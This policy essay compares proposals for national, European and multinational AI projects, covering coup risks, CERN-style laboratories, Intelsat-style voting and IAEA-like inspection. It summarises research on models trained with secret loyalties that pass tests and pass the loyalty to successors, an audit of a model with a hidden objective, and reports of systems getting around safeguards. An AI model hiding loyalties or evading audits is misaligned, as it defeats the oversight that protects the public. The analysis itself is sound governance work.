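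One reply is that the companies' data centres are just as visible, so a rival that feared American AI could attack them whether or not the companies had merged. Another is that a rival would have trouble knowing when to act, since satellite photographs don't show improvements in training methods. History suggests that states mostly attack the weapons programmes of countries that can't retaliate strongly. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Quiet cyberattacks on an American project seem much more likely than missiles. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Aschenbrenner would use nuclear deterrence to protect American data centres. That might work, but an attack on a data centre could then lead to nuclear war.

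### Control of a single system

The most serious objection is that the project's own leaders could use its AI to seize the state. People attempting a coup need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

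They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone inside a developer could train a model with a secret loyalty. That model might pass its tests and then help build the same loyalty into its successors. Or a small group could keep a powerful model to itself for a few months and use it to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons that nobody else can counter.

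All of these would be easier if one project had the only frontier model. When several companies have comparable models, each can help outsiders detect what the others are doing, and courts and opposition parties can get advice as good as the president's. With only one project, whoever controls it can deny everyone else this help. The dispute over Claude shows that a government may well want to remove limits on its own use of AI.

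Having several companies gives only partial protection, however. A chief executive could also misuse a model, and would not face the inspectors and congressional committees that a public project would have. A president could pressure the companies one at a time, and some would probably accept terms that others refused, as in the Pentagon dispute. Aschenbrenner replies that the country's constitutional safeguards have lasted more than two centuries and survived some "crazy technological revolutions". They held partly because every president needed many people to cooperate, and Davidson and his co-authors expect that to change.

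Forethought concluded, without much confidence, that one Western project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. Whether that is right depends on how the danger of concentrated power compares with the danger of companies losing control of their models as they compete. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely may accept a greater risk of tyranny to prevent it, while someone who thinks safety methods will probably work should worry more about who controls the AI. Davidson and his co-authors would avoid centralising unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and would make any central project coup-proof.

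### Checks on a national project

The table sets out several of the checks that *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes, roughly in order of how easily they fit a single project.

| Check | What it would require | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that stop the model helping anyone seize power | An outside body that approves changes to the rules and tests whether the model follows them | Staff train a secret copy without the rules |
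| Audits for secret loyalties | Independent auditors with access to weights, training data and logs | The auditors miss a well-hidden loyalty |
| Oversight by Congress | Technical staff with security clearances | The majority protects its own president |
| Limits on how many military AI systems one person can direct | Approval by several officials for large operations, enforced in software | A president overrides the limit in an emergency |
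| Several suppliers of military AI | At least two developers with comparable models | A single project makes this impossible |

An audit's success depends heavily on what the auditors can access. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. A law that let auditors question the project's model but not examine how it was made would give much weaker protection. Auditing the project's model may also be harder than the experiment, because the teams knew there was something to find and the model they audited was far less capable than one that could help run a coup.

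Congress would need to rebuild expertise it lost in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. A new office could test the project's models and explain the results in closed sessions, but its staff would need competitive salaries and a legal right of access that the president couldn't withdraw.

The supplier rule conflicts with a merger. Congress could soften the conflict by letting private companies keep developing models one generation behind the project's. Courts, journalists and legislators would then have useful tools of their own, though perhaps not good enough to catch a stronger model trying to deceive them. The companies would also stay close enough to the frontier to start racing again.

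Lawmakers would have the most bargaining power before the project began, when its leaders still needed money and had no powerful model. Annual funding would preserve some of that power, because a programme costing $125 billion a year would soon run short of money if Congress refused to renew its funding. The Commission's proposal for "broad multiyear contracting authority" would give up much of that power.

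## A European "CERN for AI"

American supporters of a national AI project cite the Manhattan Project as a model, while Europeans who want governments to build advanced AI more often cite CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that some 25 states fund jointly and that does no military work. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, found 14 proposals and three existing projects labeled "CERN for AI". Some would build frontier models, some would only test other developers' models, and some are mainly ways to get Europe more chips.

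### How CERN works

The physicist Edoardo Amaldi tried to rebuild Italian physics after the Second World War, but many of his most talented colleagues kept leaving for the United States. Seifert writes in *All sounds good except when you look* that Amaldi saw American nuclear research on a trip in 1946 and then campaigned for a shared European accelerator with no military involvement. Twelve states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year. CERN describes its founders' aims as restoring European science, stopping the brain drain and fostering peaceful cooperation.

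Much of CERN's durability comes from that convention. Member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The convention requires the laboratory to publish its results and have "no concern with work for military requirements". A state can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983, but withdrawing from a treaty is harder than cutting an item from a yearly budget.

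CERN's other advantage is its accelerator, which smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Higher energies generally need a bigger ring, so one large machine can do things that a dozen small ones can't, and the members can't split it among themselves. Most of the physicists who use it stay on their own universities' payrolls, work at CERN for a while and take home what they learn, so each country benefits even though the machine is somewhere else.

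### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024). The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, described in two reports what that might involve. The first, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024), estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

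| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Connections between them | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
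| Other running costs | €1 billion | |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

The electricity figure looks too high, since the assumptions behind it give about €0.9 billion, but that hardly changes the total.

Each superchip contains two chips, so the laboratory would have 400,000 chips on at most five campuses. Under the assumptions used earlier for Solstice, the American government's planned machine, a campus with 80,000 chips could reach SB 53's frontier threshold in about two weeks. Juijn and colleagues expected this much compute to make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026. It probably wouldn't now, because their three-year budget is less than 5 percent of what the five big American companies may spend on capital projects this year.

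They argue that a much smaller laboratory would waste its money, because most users choose the best model and a slightly worse one may attract almost nobody. They say that if the project failed, it could still rent its chips to companies and academics. That would recover some of the money, but the chips would lose value every year.

Juijn and colleagues also advise against trying to beat the American companies by using the same methods. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on approaches to trustworthy AI that companies neglect. One might combine neural networks with formal logic, and another might build systems with a mathematical proof that they can't go beyond set limits. Others might build systems that imitate human reasoning, so that their behaviour is easier to predict, or work on mechanistic interpretability, which looks inside a model for the patterns that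 produce its behaviour. The laboratory could still train large general models to earn money and gain experience.

### Management, security and control

The second report, *Building CERN for AI*, covers how to run such an institution. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) would reserve at least a quarter of spending on staff and compute for foundational research, because they expect money to shift towards projects with quick results otherwise. The rest would go to training large models, applications such as managing power grids, and hardware.

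Petropoulos and colleagues base their management model on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the internet's forerunner. A programme director proposes one ambitious goal and spends three months refining and defending a plan to reach it. If the plan survives, the director gets five to seven years and wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. Petropoulos and colleagues would be content if only about a tenth of the programmes met their goals, provided those successes were big enough.

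ARPA mostly pays outsiders for research, which suits open science but not work that could help an attacker. The second report therefore proposes adding permanent in-house teams for sensitive projects and for scaling up large models. This combination also helps politically, since outside programmes can send money to many member states while the sensitive work stays in one place.

Security would have two tiers. The lower tier, for open research, would keep out amateurs and opportunistic criminals. The upper tier would aim to stop organised crime, disloyal insiders and most routine operations by capable states. On the scale that the CFG borrows from RAND, the upper tier covers attackers with budgets of up to about $10 million, while the most serious state operations have $1 billion. A foreign government might well spend that much to steal the weights of a successful model. Juijn and colleagues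 accept that the laboratory may need stronger security later, but upgrades would not recover weights that had already been stolen.

The laboratory would begin by publishing its models. Once they became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to vetted companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and run those models itself. This would partly resolve the conflict between openness and safety that a fully open frontier model would create.

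A board of national representatives would appoint and could dismiss the executive director, and would approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models. Unlike at CERN, votes would depend partly on how much each country paid, giving the biggest contributors the most say. Two expert boards would advise the representatives and carry out audits. One would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission, and the other whether its security and release rules worked. Voters could in principle remove the governments behind the board, which makes it more accountable than Anthropic's trust. But that accountability is indirect, and few people would choose a government based on how its delegate voted on a model release.

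Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join EU countries as founders. Later members could start with access only to the lower security tier, and the board could suspend or expel a country that passed sensitive technology to others.

### A treaty or an EU body

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has long campaigned for a CERN for AI. In 2023 they complained that the Commission in effect hands its AI money back to member states through many modest, disconnected investments. Their proposal is closer to the original CERN than the CFG's. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they argue that a group of willing countries should set up the laboratory by treaty, at a single site, on the principles that made CERN work. At CERN, all funding is public and each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the governing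 council.

The CFG would accept private money and use a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that lets the EU run research programmes with countries and companies. It chose this form mainly for speed. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957, four years after the convention was signed. At that pace, a treaty signed in 2027 would produce a working machine in 2031. A treaty could move faster than that, because CERN's founders had a provisional council working before theirs took effect, and data centres are quicker to build than accelerators were in the 1950s.

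Public money would protect the laboratory from investors who want faster releases, a conflict Juijn and colleagues also foresee. But raising enough would be hard. Their plan would cost about €10.5 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of the yearly budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. They suggest joint borrowing as one option, since EU countries borrowed more than €700 billion together during the pandemic, but the laboratory would then have to earn enough to help repay the loan.

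The EU's chief scientific advisers had recommended a looser, distributed institute to support scientists who use AI. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts their decentralised approach with the CFG's. So far the Commission has mostly taken the advisers' approach.

### What Europe has started

The Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE, on 3 November 2025. It is a "virtual institute" with no site of its own that links existing computing centres and research groups. The pilot has €107 million, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*. A further €600 million will pay for researchers' access to AI gigafactories, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. Together, the two sums are about 2 percent of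 the CFG's budget. Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* mentions one planned call of €30 million for models in fields such as materials science and climate change. At the end of August 2026, RAISE was still a pilot and was recruiting its academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

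The gigafactories that RAISE plans to use don't exist yet. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan relies on €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors, but that only about €1 billion is committed. The chips will come from America. The Commission wants the sites operating by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

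If all seven are built, Europe will have at least 700,000 chips, well above the 400,000 in the Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) plan. But the public would pay for only a third of them. If its share of access matches its share of the funding, it would get about 233,000 chips, split among many users. CFG's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* suggests that RAISE become the main user of the public share. RAISE would then need a central research team, which it doesn't have.

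The newest project comes closer to von der Leyen's promise. By early December 2026, European countries had agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab for work on frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a public-private venture with just over €1 billion in initial funding, due to start in the second quarter of 2027. If the lab spent €1 billion on hardware alone, it could buy about 16,000 chips at the CFG's prices, enough to reach SB 53's threshold in roughly ten weeks. That would support serious research, but the lab also has to pay its staff, and €1 billion would cover only about six days of Anthropic's operating expenses at their recent rate.

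| | Legal basis | Money | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Treaty | Member states, long-term | One laboratory |
| CFG's plan | EU law | €30–35 billion over three years, public and private | One research centre, up to five computing sites |
| Hoos and Irgens's plan | Treaty | Public and long-term | One laboratory |
| RAISE | EU research programmes | €107 million, plus €600 million for computing access | No site of its own |
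| Gigafactories | Public tender | €10 billion public and €20 billion private, mostly not yet committed | Up to seven sites |
| European Future AI Lab | Public-private venture | Just over €1 billion to start | Not announced |

### The complaint about the name

In February 2025 von der Leyen called the gigafactories "akin to" CERN, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). EURAXESS, the Commission's website for researchers, described RAISE as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'" in *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025). Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of taking a popular idea and changing its meaning.

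They are right about both projects. RAISE has no treaty and no central laboratory, and the gigafactories are data centres that depend on private investors for most of their funding. The projects may still be useful. A biologist in Copenhagen who needs computing time may be better off with RAISE than with a large institute in another country, and Nebojša Nakićenović, deputy chair of the Commission's scientific advisers, called the gigafactory partnership a "great initiative". But if the name leads ministers to believe they have already paid for a CERN for AI, they may see no need to fund a real one.

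### How far the comparison holds

As in 1950, Europe's scientists are leaving for America and the equipment costs more than most single countries would pay, but the comparison is weak on most other points. Juijn and colleagues report that only 71 percent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, and that more than 13 percent move to the United States.

CERN's member states lose nothing when it publishes a discovery such as the Higgs boson, which can't be sold or used as a weapon. But they would have good reasons to keep a powerful AI model to themselves, and both CFG reports include work on cyber defence that CERN's convention might well forbid. Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1957, may be the better precedent. Its members wanted to sell reactors, so several put their national designs ahead of the joint programme, which was in crisis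 by the late 1960s.

AI researchers can also choose among employers, whereas particle physicists must go to CERN to use the world's largest collider. The CFG allows an average of €500,000 a year per employee, which is generous for a public body, but it also reports that Google DeepMind has offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares. EuroHPC has struggled to fill even ordinary posts. By the end of 2023 it had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total staff of 36, which it blamed on its small administration and a shortage of specialists.

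The biggest difference from CERN is how long the machines last. CERN's Proton Synchrotron dates from 1959 and still feeds particles into the Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008 and should run into the 2040s. AI chips last about four years. Replacing €13 billion worth of them that often would cost €3.25 billion a year, more than twice CERN's annual budget, excluding electricity and staff. Governments could sign a treaty to fund this, but they would have to keep buying new machines, which would make the commitment much harder to honor than CERN's.

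CERN also had decades to catch up. American laboratories made many of the big discoveries of the 1960s and 1970s, and CERN dominates today partly because Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993. A physics result is still worth having ten years late, but in AI the deadline may be much shorter. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that an EU envoy set out that timeline for AI in November 2026, which would end just as the gigafactories opened.

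### A safety laboratory or one more competitor

Reddel and Pataki argue in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a public laboratory would avoid AI companies' dangerous competition because it would serve society rather than shareholders. The CFG estimates that the AI industry spends about 2 percent of its research budget on safety, though the figure depends on what counts as safety research. Spending a quarter of a €31.5 billion budget on safety would provide almost €8 billion over three years, enough to make a real difference to the field.

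A large public laboratory could do some things that outside researchers can't. It could follow a powerful model through every stage of training, as researchers can now do with the much weaker Apertus, and publish the failures. It could also develop chips that help inspectors verify how people use the chips, which a future treaty between rival countries would probably need.

The case against starts from the same budget, three-quarters of which could go to larger models, applications and hardware. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to improve European competitiveness "from day one" and eventually to advance the most capable systems in the world. A laboratory with those goals would have reasons to hurry even without shareholders. Some of its safety work would also speed up AI, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is a better product. The CFG counts on this, saying that trustworthy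 models would get hospitals and manufacturers to adopt AI.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* is even more skeptical. It argues that a new European laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading developers unless they pause, and that the bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement rather than research. It proposes that governments first agree on binding red lines and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This may underrate research, since inspectors need reliable tests to tell when a model has crossed a red line. But the essay is right that better safety methods won't help much if companies are free to ignore them.

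The racing model of Armstrong and his co-authors shows when a European entrant would do harm. In the earlier example, an American project with a capability of 0.9 raced a Chinese one at 0.6, and the chance of disaster was 70 percent. A European laboratory at 0.5 would change nothing, because the leader only has to worry about its closest rival. At 0.8, the European laboratory would become the closest rival, and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 percent.

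That assumes Europeans would consider an American success as bad as a disaster, which seems unlikely. If they valued an American success at three-quarters of their own, they would gain nothing by cutting safety to overtake the Americans, and the chance of disaster would stay at 70 percent. So a European laboratory would be safest if it stayed behind or saw the leading American developer as a partner.

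European leaders want both caution and speed. In September 2026, von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). That was about two months before the EU envoy's warning about catching up. The Future AI Lab's stated purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. With €1 billion, it is unlikely to get close enough to the leading developers to make the race worse. It could do useful safety research, but only if its members set aside money for that, as the CFG proposed, before they start asking for a competitive model.

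## One multinational project for the most advanced AI

A European laboratory would add one more developer to the race. Other proposals would merge the leading developers into a single project under several governments, so that it had no competitors and could pause to test a model without losing its lead. Its success would depend on who joined, who controlled the project and what happened to everyone outside it.

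### A gradual merger

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a blog post from soon after he left OpenAI in 2024, calls his version a "CERN for AI". It would start with a few companies and countries and grow into the world's leading developer in four stages:

1. The members build secure chips and data centres. Brundage says today's big AI data centres are insecure and the secure ones are small. He wants protection against even the best-funded state spies.
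2. They attack one another's models to find flaws, and consult governments and the public on how much risk to accept. His example is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for each new level of capability.
3. They pool chips, engineers and trade secrets, and build AI far beyond human intelligence.
4. They share the results with the world, partly through distilled models, which are smaller ones trained to imitate the best.

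Security comes first because pooling would make a theft far more damaging. Brundage considers pooling the most dangerous stage of his plan and expects it to speed up progress. The plan would slow AI down only if the members used their lead to pause.

He wants the United States to lead from the start. Its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early, as would the EU in some form and countries that supply the chip industry, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China could not stay out for long, given its strength in AI.

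Nobody would have to take a big risk at once. One company might contribute 1 percent of its compute, then raise that to 3 percent after a rival matched it. Members could also make pledges that bind them only once enough others have signed. The early rounds would achieve little, though. If five companies with equal compute each gave the same share of it, the project would be a sixth developer, weaker than the other five, until that share passed one sixth.

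Brundage leaves the voting rules open. He suggests that the biggest decisions should need the widest agreement, and that randomly chosen citizens might make some of them, because a country with a secret project could use its vote to slow the joint project. The project would keep the model weights in its own data centres, on one site or several, and nobody could remove them without a visible series of approvals. Members would spy on frontier projects elsewhere, much as states already do. Outsiders would have access to at least the weaker models.

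### One legal laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint project that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. States that signed its treaty would outlaw every other training run above 10^24 operations and make cloud companies enforce the limit. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

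The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaks. They would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and try to match them with designs they could prove safe. If they couldn't find a proof, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. This is by far the slowest of the proposals for a joint project.

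Hausenloy and colleagues promise signatories an equitable share of the benefits, beginning with medical and scientific discoveries. States that refused to sign would lose access to AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines. The paper proposes no voting rule. In a companion paper, *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) promise "democratic oversight" and expect world leaders and AI experts to judge when new work is safe, but don't explain what happens if the leaders and experts disagree.

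The 10^24 limit is very low. A run of that size takes about 694,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips at 40 percent of full speed, which would cost $1.7 million at $2.50 an hour. The larger Apertus model used nearly seven times as much computing, so Switzerland would have broken the ban with a model well behind the frontier. In 2023 the MAGIC paper cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, but far more can spend $1.7 million. The paper also recommends lowering the limit as training methods improve, which would increase the number of organisations to watch.

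Hausenloy and his co-authors set political feasibility aside. Miotti, one of the co-authors, now emphasizes the ban. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti 2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot.

### How Intelsat shared out power

Forethought, the Oxford research group that was wary of a single Western project, has looked for a more practical model. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

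In the early 1960s, the United States wanted a quick success in space after the Soviet Union had achieved several firsts. It also feared that AT&T, its dominant telephone company, would build a private satellite network that served only rich countries. A 1962 law created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first was launched in 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat could broadcast the moon landing around the world.

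Members invested money, paid for what they used and received a return. Their votes depended on their expected use, measured by international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes. That share fell as more countries joined, but the founding agreement kept it from going below 50.5 percent.

The Americans still needed allies for 14 kinds of important decision. These required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Suppose Washington wanted a launch contract that every European member opposed. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so even with their support the contract would fail. But if the deadlock lasted 60 days, the extra votes needed for launches, contracts and budgets fell to 8.5 percent. The Americans and their three partners could then approve the contract with

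60.1 + 8.5 = 68.6 percent

The Europeans could delay the contract but could not stop it by themselves. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The allies accepted these terms because the founding agreement was temporary and they expected the American lead to shrink, which it did. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, ended COMSAT's role as manager by 1979, and allowed regional satellite systems. Competition from those systems and from undersea fibre-optic cables weakened Intelsat, and its members privatized it in 2001.

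### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on this history. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join by buying shares. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder because leaving it out might make it easier for China to join.

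The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members and don't train models above 10^27 operations without permission. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

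If countries bought all the shares on sale, the Americans would need another 14.7 percentage points to win a major vote. The other eight founders together have 15, so their unanimous support would be just enough. But companies can also buy shares, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would vote, and the American part of those votes would be

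52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 percent

That is more than two-thirds, so only the rule about founders would prevent the United States from making every major decision alone. Under that rule, four of the eight allies could block it. However, the draft treaty's voting clause omits the rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. American allies would be foolish to sign the treaty in that form.

Each founding country would hold an encrypted piece of the model's weights, and six would have to cooperate to unlock them. Half the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy, but while a model is running, its weights can normally be read from the chips' memory. A president who seized an American data centre while the model was running might therefore get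 the weights. The kill switches would defend against that unless soldiers at the site had disconnected them.

The owners would divide the profits in proportion to their shares. If the project made $100 billion in a year, the United States would receive $52 billion, or about $150 per American. The 10 percent for countries in good standing would be split half equally among them and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Nigeria would get roughly $170 million, or some 70 cents per person. Countries not in good standing would get nothing and would lose all AI-related trade.

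The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought admits that this would speed up AI development, but accepts that because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause for months at a crucial point.

Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's smaller members gained power in the negotiations for its permanent agreement because the United States had lost some of its technological lead. AGI might make the American lead permanent, leaving the allies with little to bargain with.

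| | Brundage's gradual merger | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States first, then allies and chip-supplying countries, with China later | All states that sign, ideally including the United States and China | Nine founders, and others that buy shares |
| Voting | Open, with wider agreement for bigger decisions | No rule given | 52 percent American, with two-thirds needed for major decisions |
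| Location | One or several secure sites | A neutral country, perhaps Singapore | Half the compute in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Custody of the weights | The project's data centres, with many approvals needed to remove them | One isolated facility | An encrypted piece for each founder |
| Benefits | Discoveries and access to models for everyone | Equitable shares for signatories | Profits according to shares, with 10 percent for countries in good standing |
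| Outsiders | Surveillance of rival projects, some access to models | No AI chips | Benefits if they limit training, no AI trade if they don't |

### Whether inspectors should come first

A ban on training outside the project is of little use if nobody can check compliance. Many who accept the need for international control would therefore start with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors measure the nuclear material that states declare, fit seals and cameras, and report violations that can go to the UN Security Council. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that inspects chemical weapons sites, argue that the world has governed dangers like nuclear weapons before and can do the same with AI.

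Inspectors could count AI chips and sample their records. Suppose a country has a million registered AI chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a banned run. If the chips kept tamper-proof logs, inspectors who checked 600 at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 5,000 (1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 0.95). This sampling would miss any chips the country had never registered. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when its inspectors visited declared sites while a secret weapons programme went on in undeclared facilities, some of them on the same grounds. An AI inspectorate would need a register that tracks chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few factories make them.

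MAGIC would need the same register and inspectors to enforce its ban. Hausenloy and his co-authors say that an auditing body could complement their laboratory, but they think checks on finished models come too late, because dangerous abilities may appear during training. That is a reason to inspect training runs as they happen, which doesn't require a monopoly. An inspectorate is the better place to start, since it can work without a joint laboratory.

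Under an international inspection agency, companies would keep racing up to whatever limit the inspectors enforced, and each could still keep its safety research to itself. Setting up the agency might also take too long. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, but the treaty that obliges most countries to accept full inspections took effect only in 1970. Intelsat's founders, by contrast, signed their agreement two years after the American law, partly because there were few of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a quicker route, in which a network of existing national AI safety institutes would oversee training above a set amount of compute.

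### One project's mistakes, and its owners' power

Merging AI projects into one could reduce the risk of accidents that would harm everyone, although critics call a single project a single point of failure. If five separate projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). One equally safe project would have a 10 percent chance. Its risk could be higher if its staff became complacent, and nobody outside would have a comparable model with which to check its work.

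Theft and capture are bigger worries. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project shared among countries could hardly keep its technology from spreading, and thought this alone might defeat the proposal. Every new member country brings more staff and officials, some of whom may be spies. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that giving one institution copies of the leading companies' models could make the models less secure, and that the companies could come to dominate the institution because they know so much more.

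A government that captured the project could also use its AI for a coup. Brundage replies that where the AI is located doesn't determine who directs it, so many people can share control of a central project. Electricity companies work somewhat like this, because regulators limit what a local monopoly may do. But a regulator can call the police if an electricity company ignores it, and there might be nobody able to stop a country that seized a superintelligent system. Forethought's split keys and kill switches address this danger more directly than voting rights do, but they would have to work the first time anyone tried to get around them.

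### Reasons to join

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would own any models its contractors built, so the companies would give up a great deal. Brundage thinks they might still join for the prestige and the business, or to avoid strict regulation or nationalization. That last motive looks stronger after the 2026 disputes between Anthropic and the US government. He also notes that companies would probably need an antitrust exemption to cooperate so closely.

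Forethought argues that a multinational project would let the United States share costs, gain foreign researchers and have first claim on advanced chips. Its allies could also make threats. The Netherlands, for example, could in theory refuse to supply American factories with the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It is hard to imagine the Dutch doing this to the country that guarantees their defence. Forethought concedes that such threats are far from likely today, and expects them to become plausible only if leaders believe that superintelligence is close.

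China would have even less reason to join on these terms. It would have to stop its own frontier training unless a body with an American majority gave permission. Even if it bought every share on sale, it would have 23 percent of the votes, too few to block anything alone. Forethought tells the US government that the plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI", which China would object to. If China stayed out, the race between countries would continue.

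The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on something similar in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Brundage accepts that his plan could fail in the same way, but points out that AI began in private companies and that some stages of its supply chain have very few suppliers. His small matching steps are also a sensible way to settle who goes first. They would be harder to arrange between governments than between companies, because each government would have to trust the other's figures, which again requires inspectors.

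### What governments called for in 2026

In 2026, governments talked much more about jointly overseeing frontier AI than about jointly building it. At a private lunch in June with leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing binding followed.

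The most specific appeal came in September from Norway and Finland. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns that some systems have already got around safeguards in tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it with the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and let outside experts examine them. They also want UN members to consider a new body, which would resemble the IAEA, to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign, so the call lacks the support of the countries with most of the frontier developers.

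Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a global "technology stability" body. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that for the American president "the only thing that matters is beating China" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Wall Street Journal). Anthony Aguirre, who leads the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN to rein in the race to superintelligence but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

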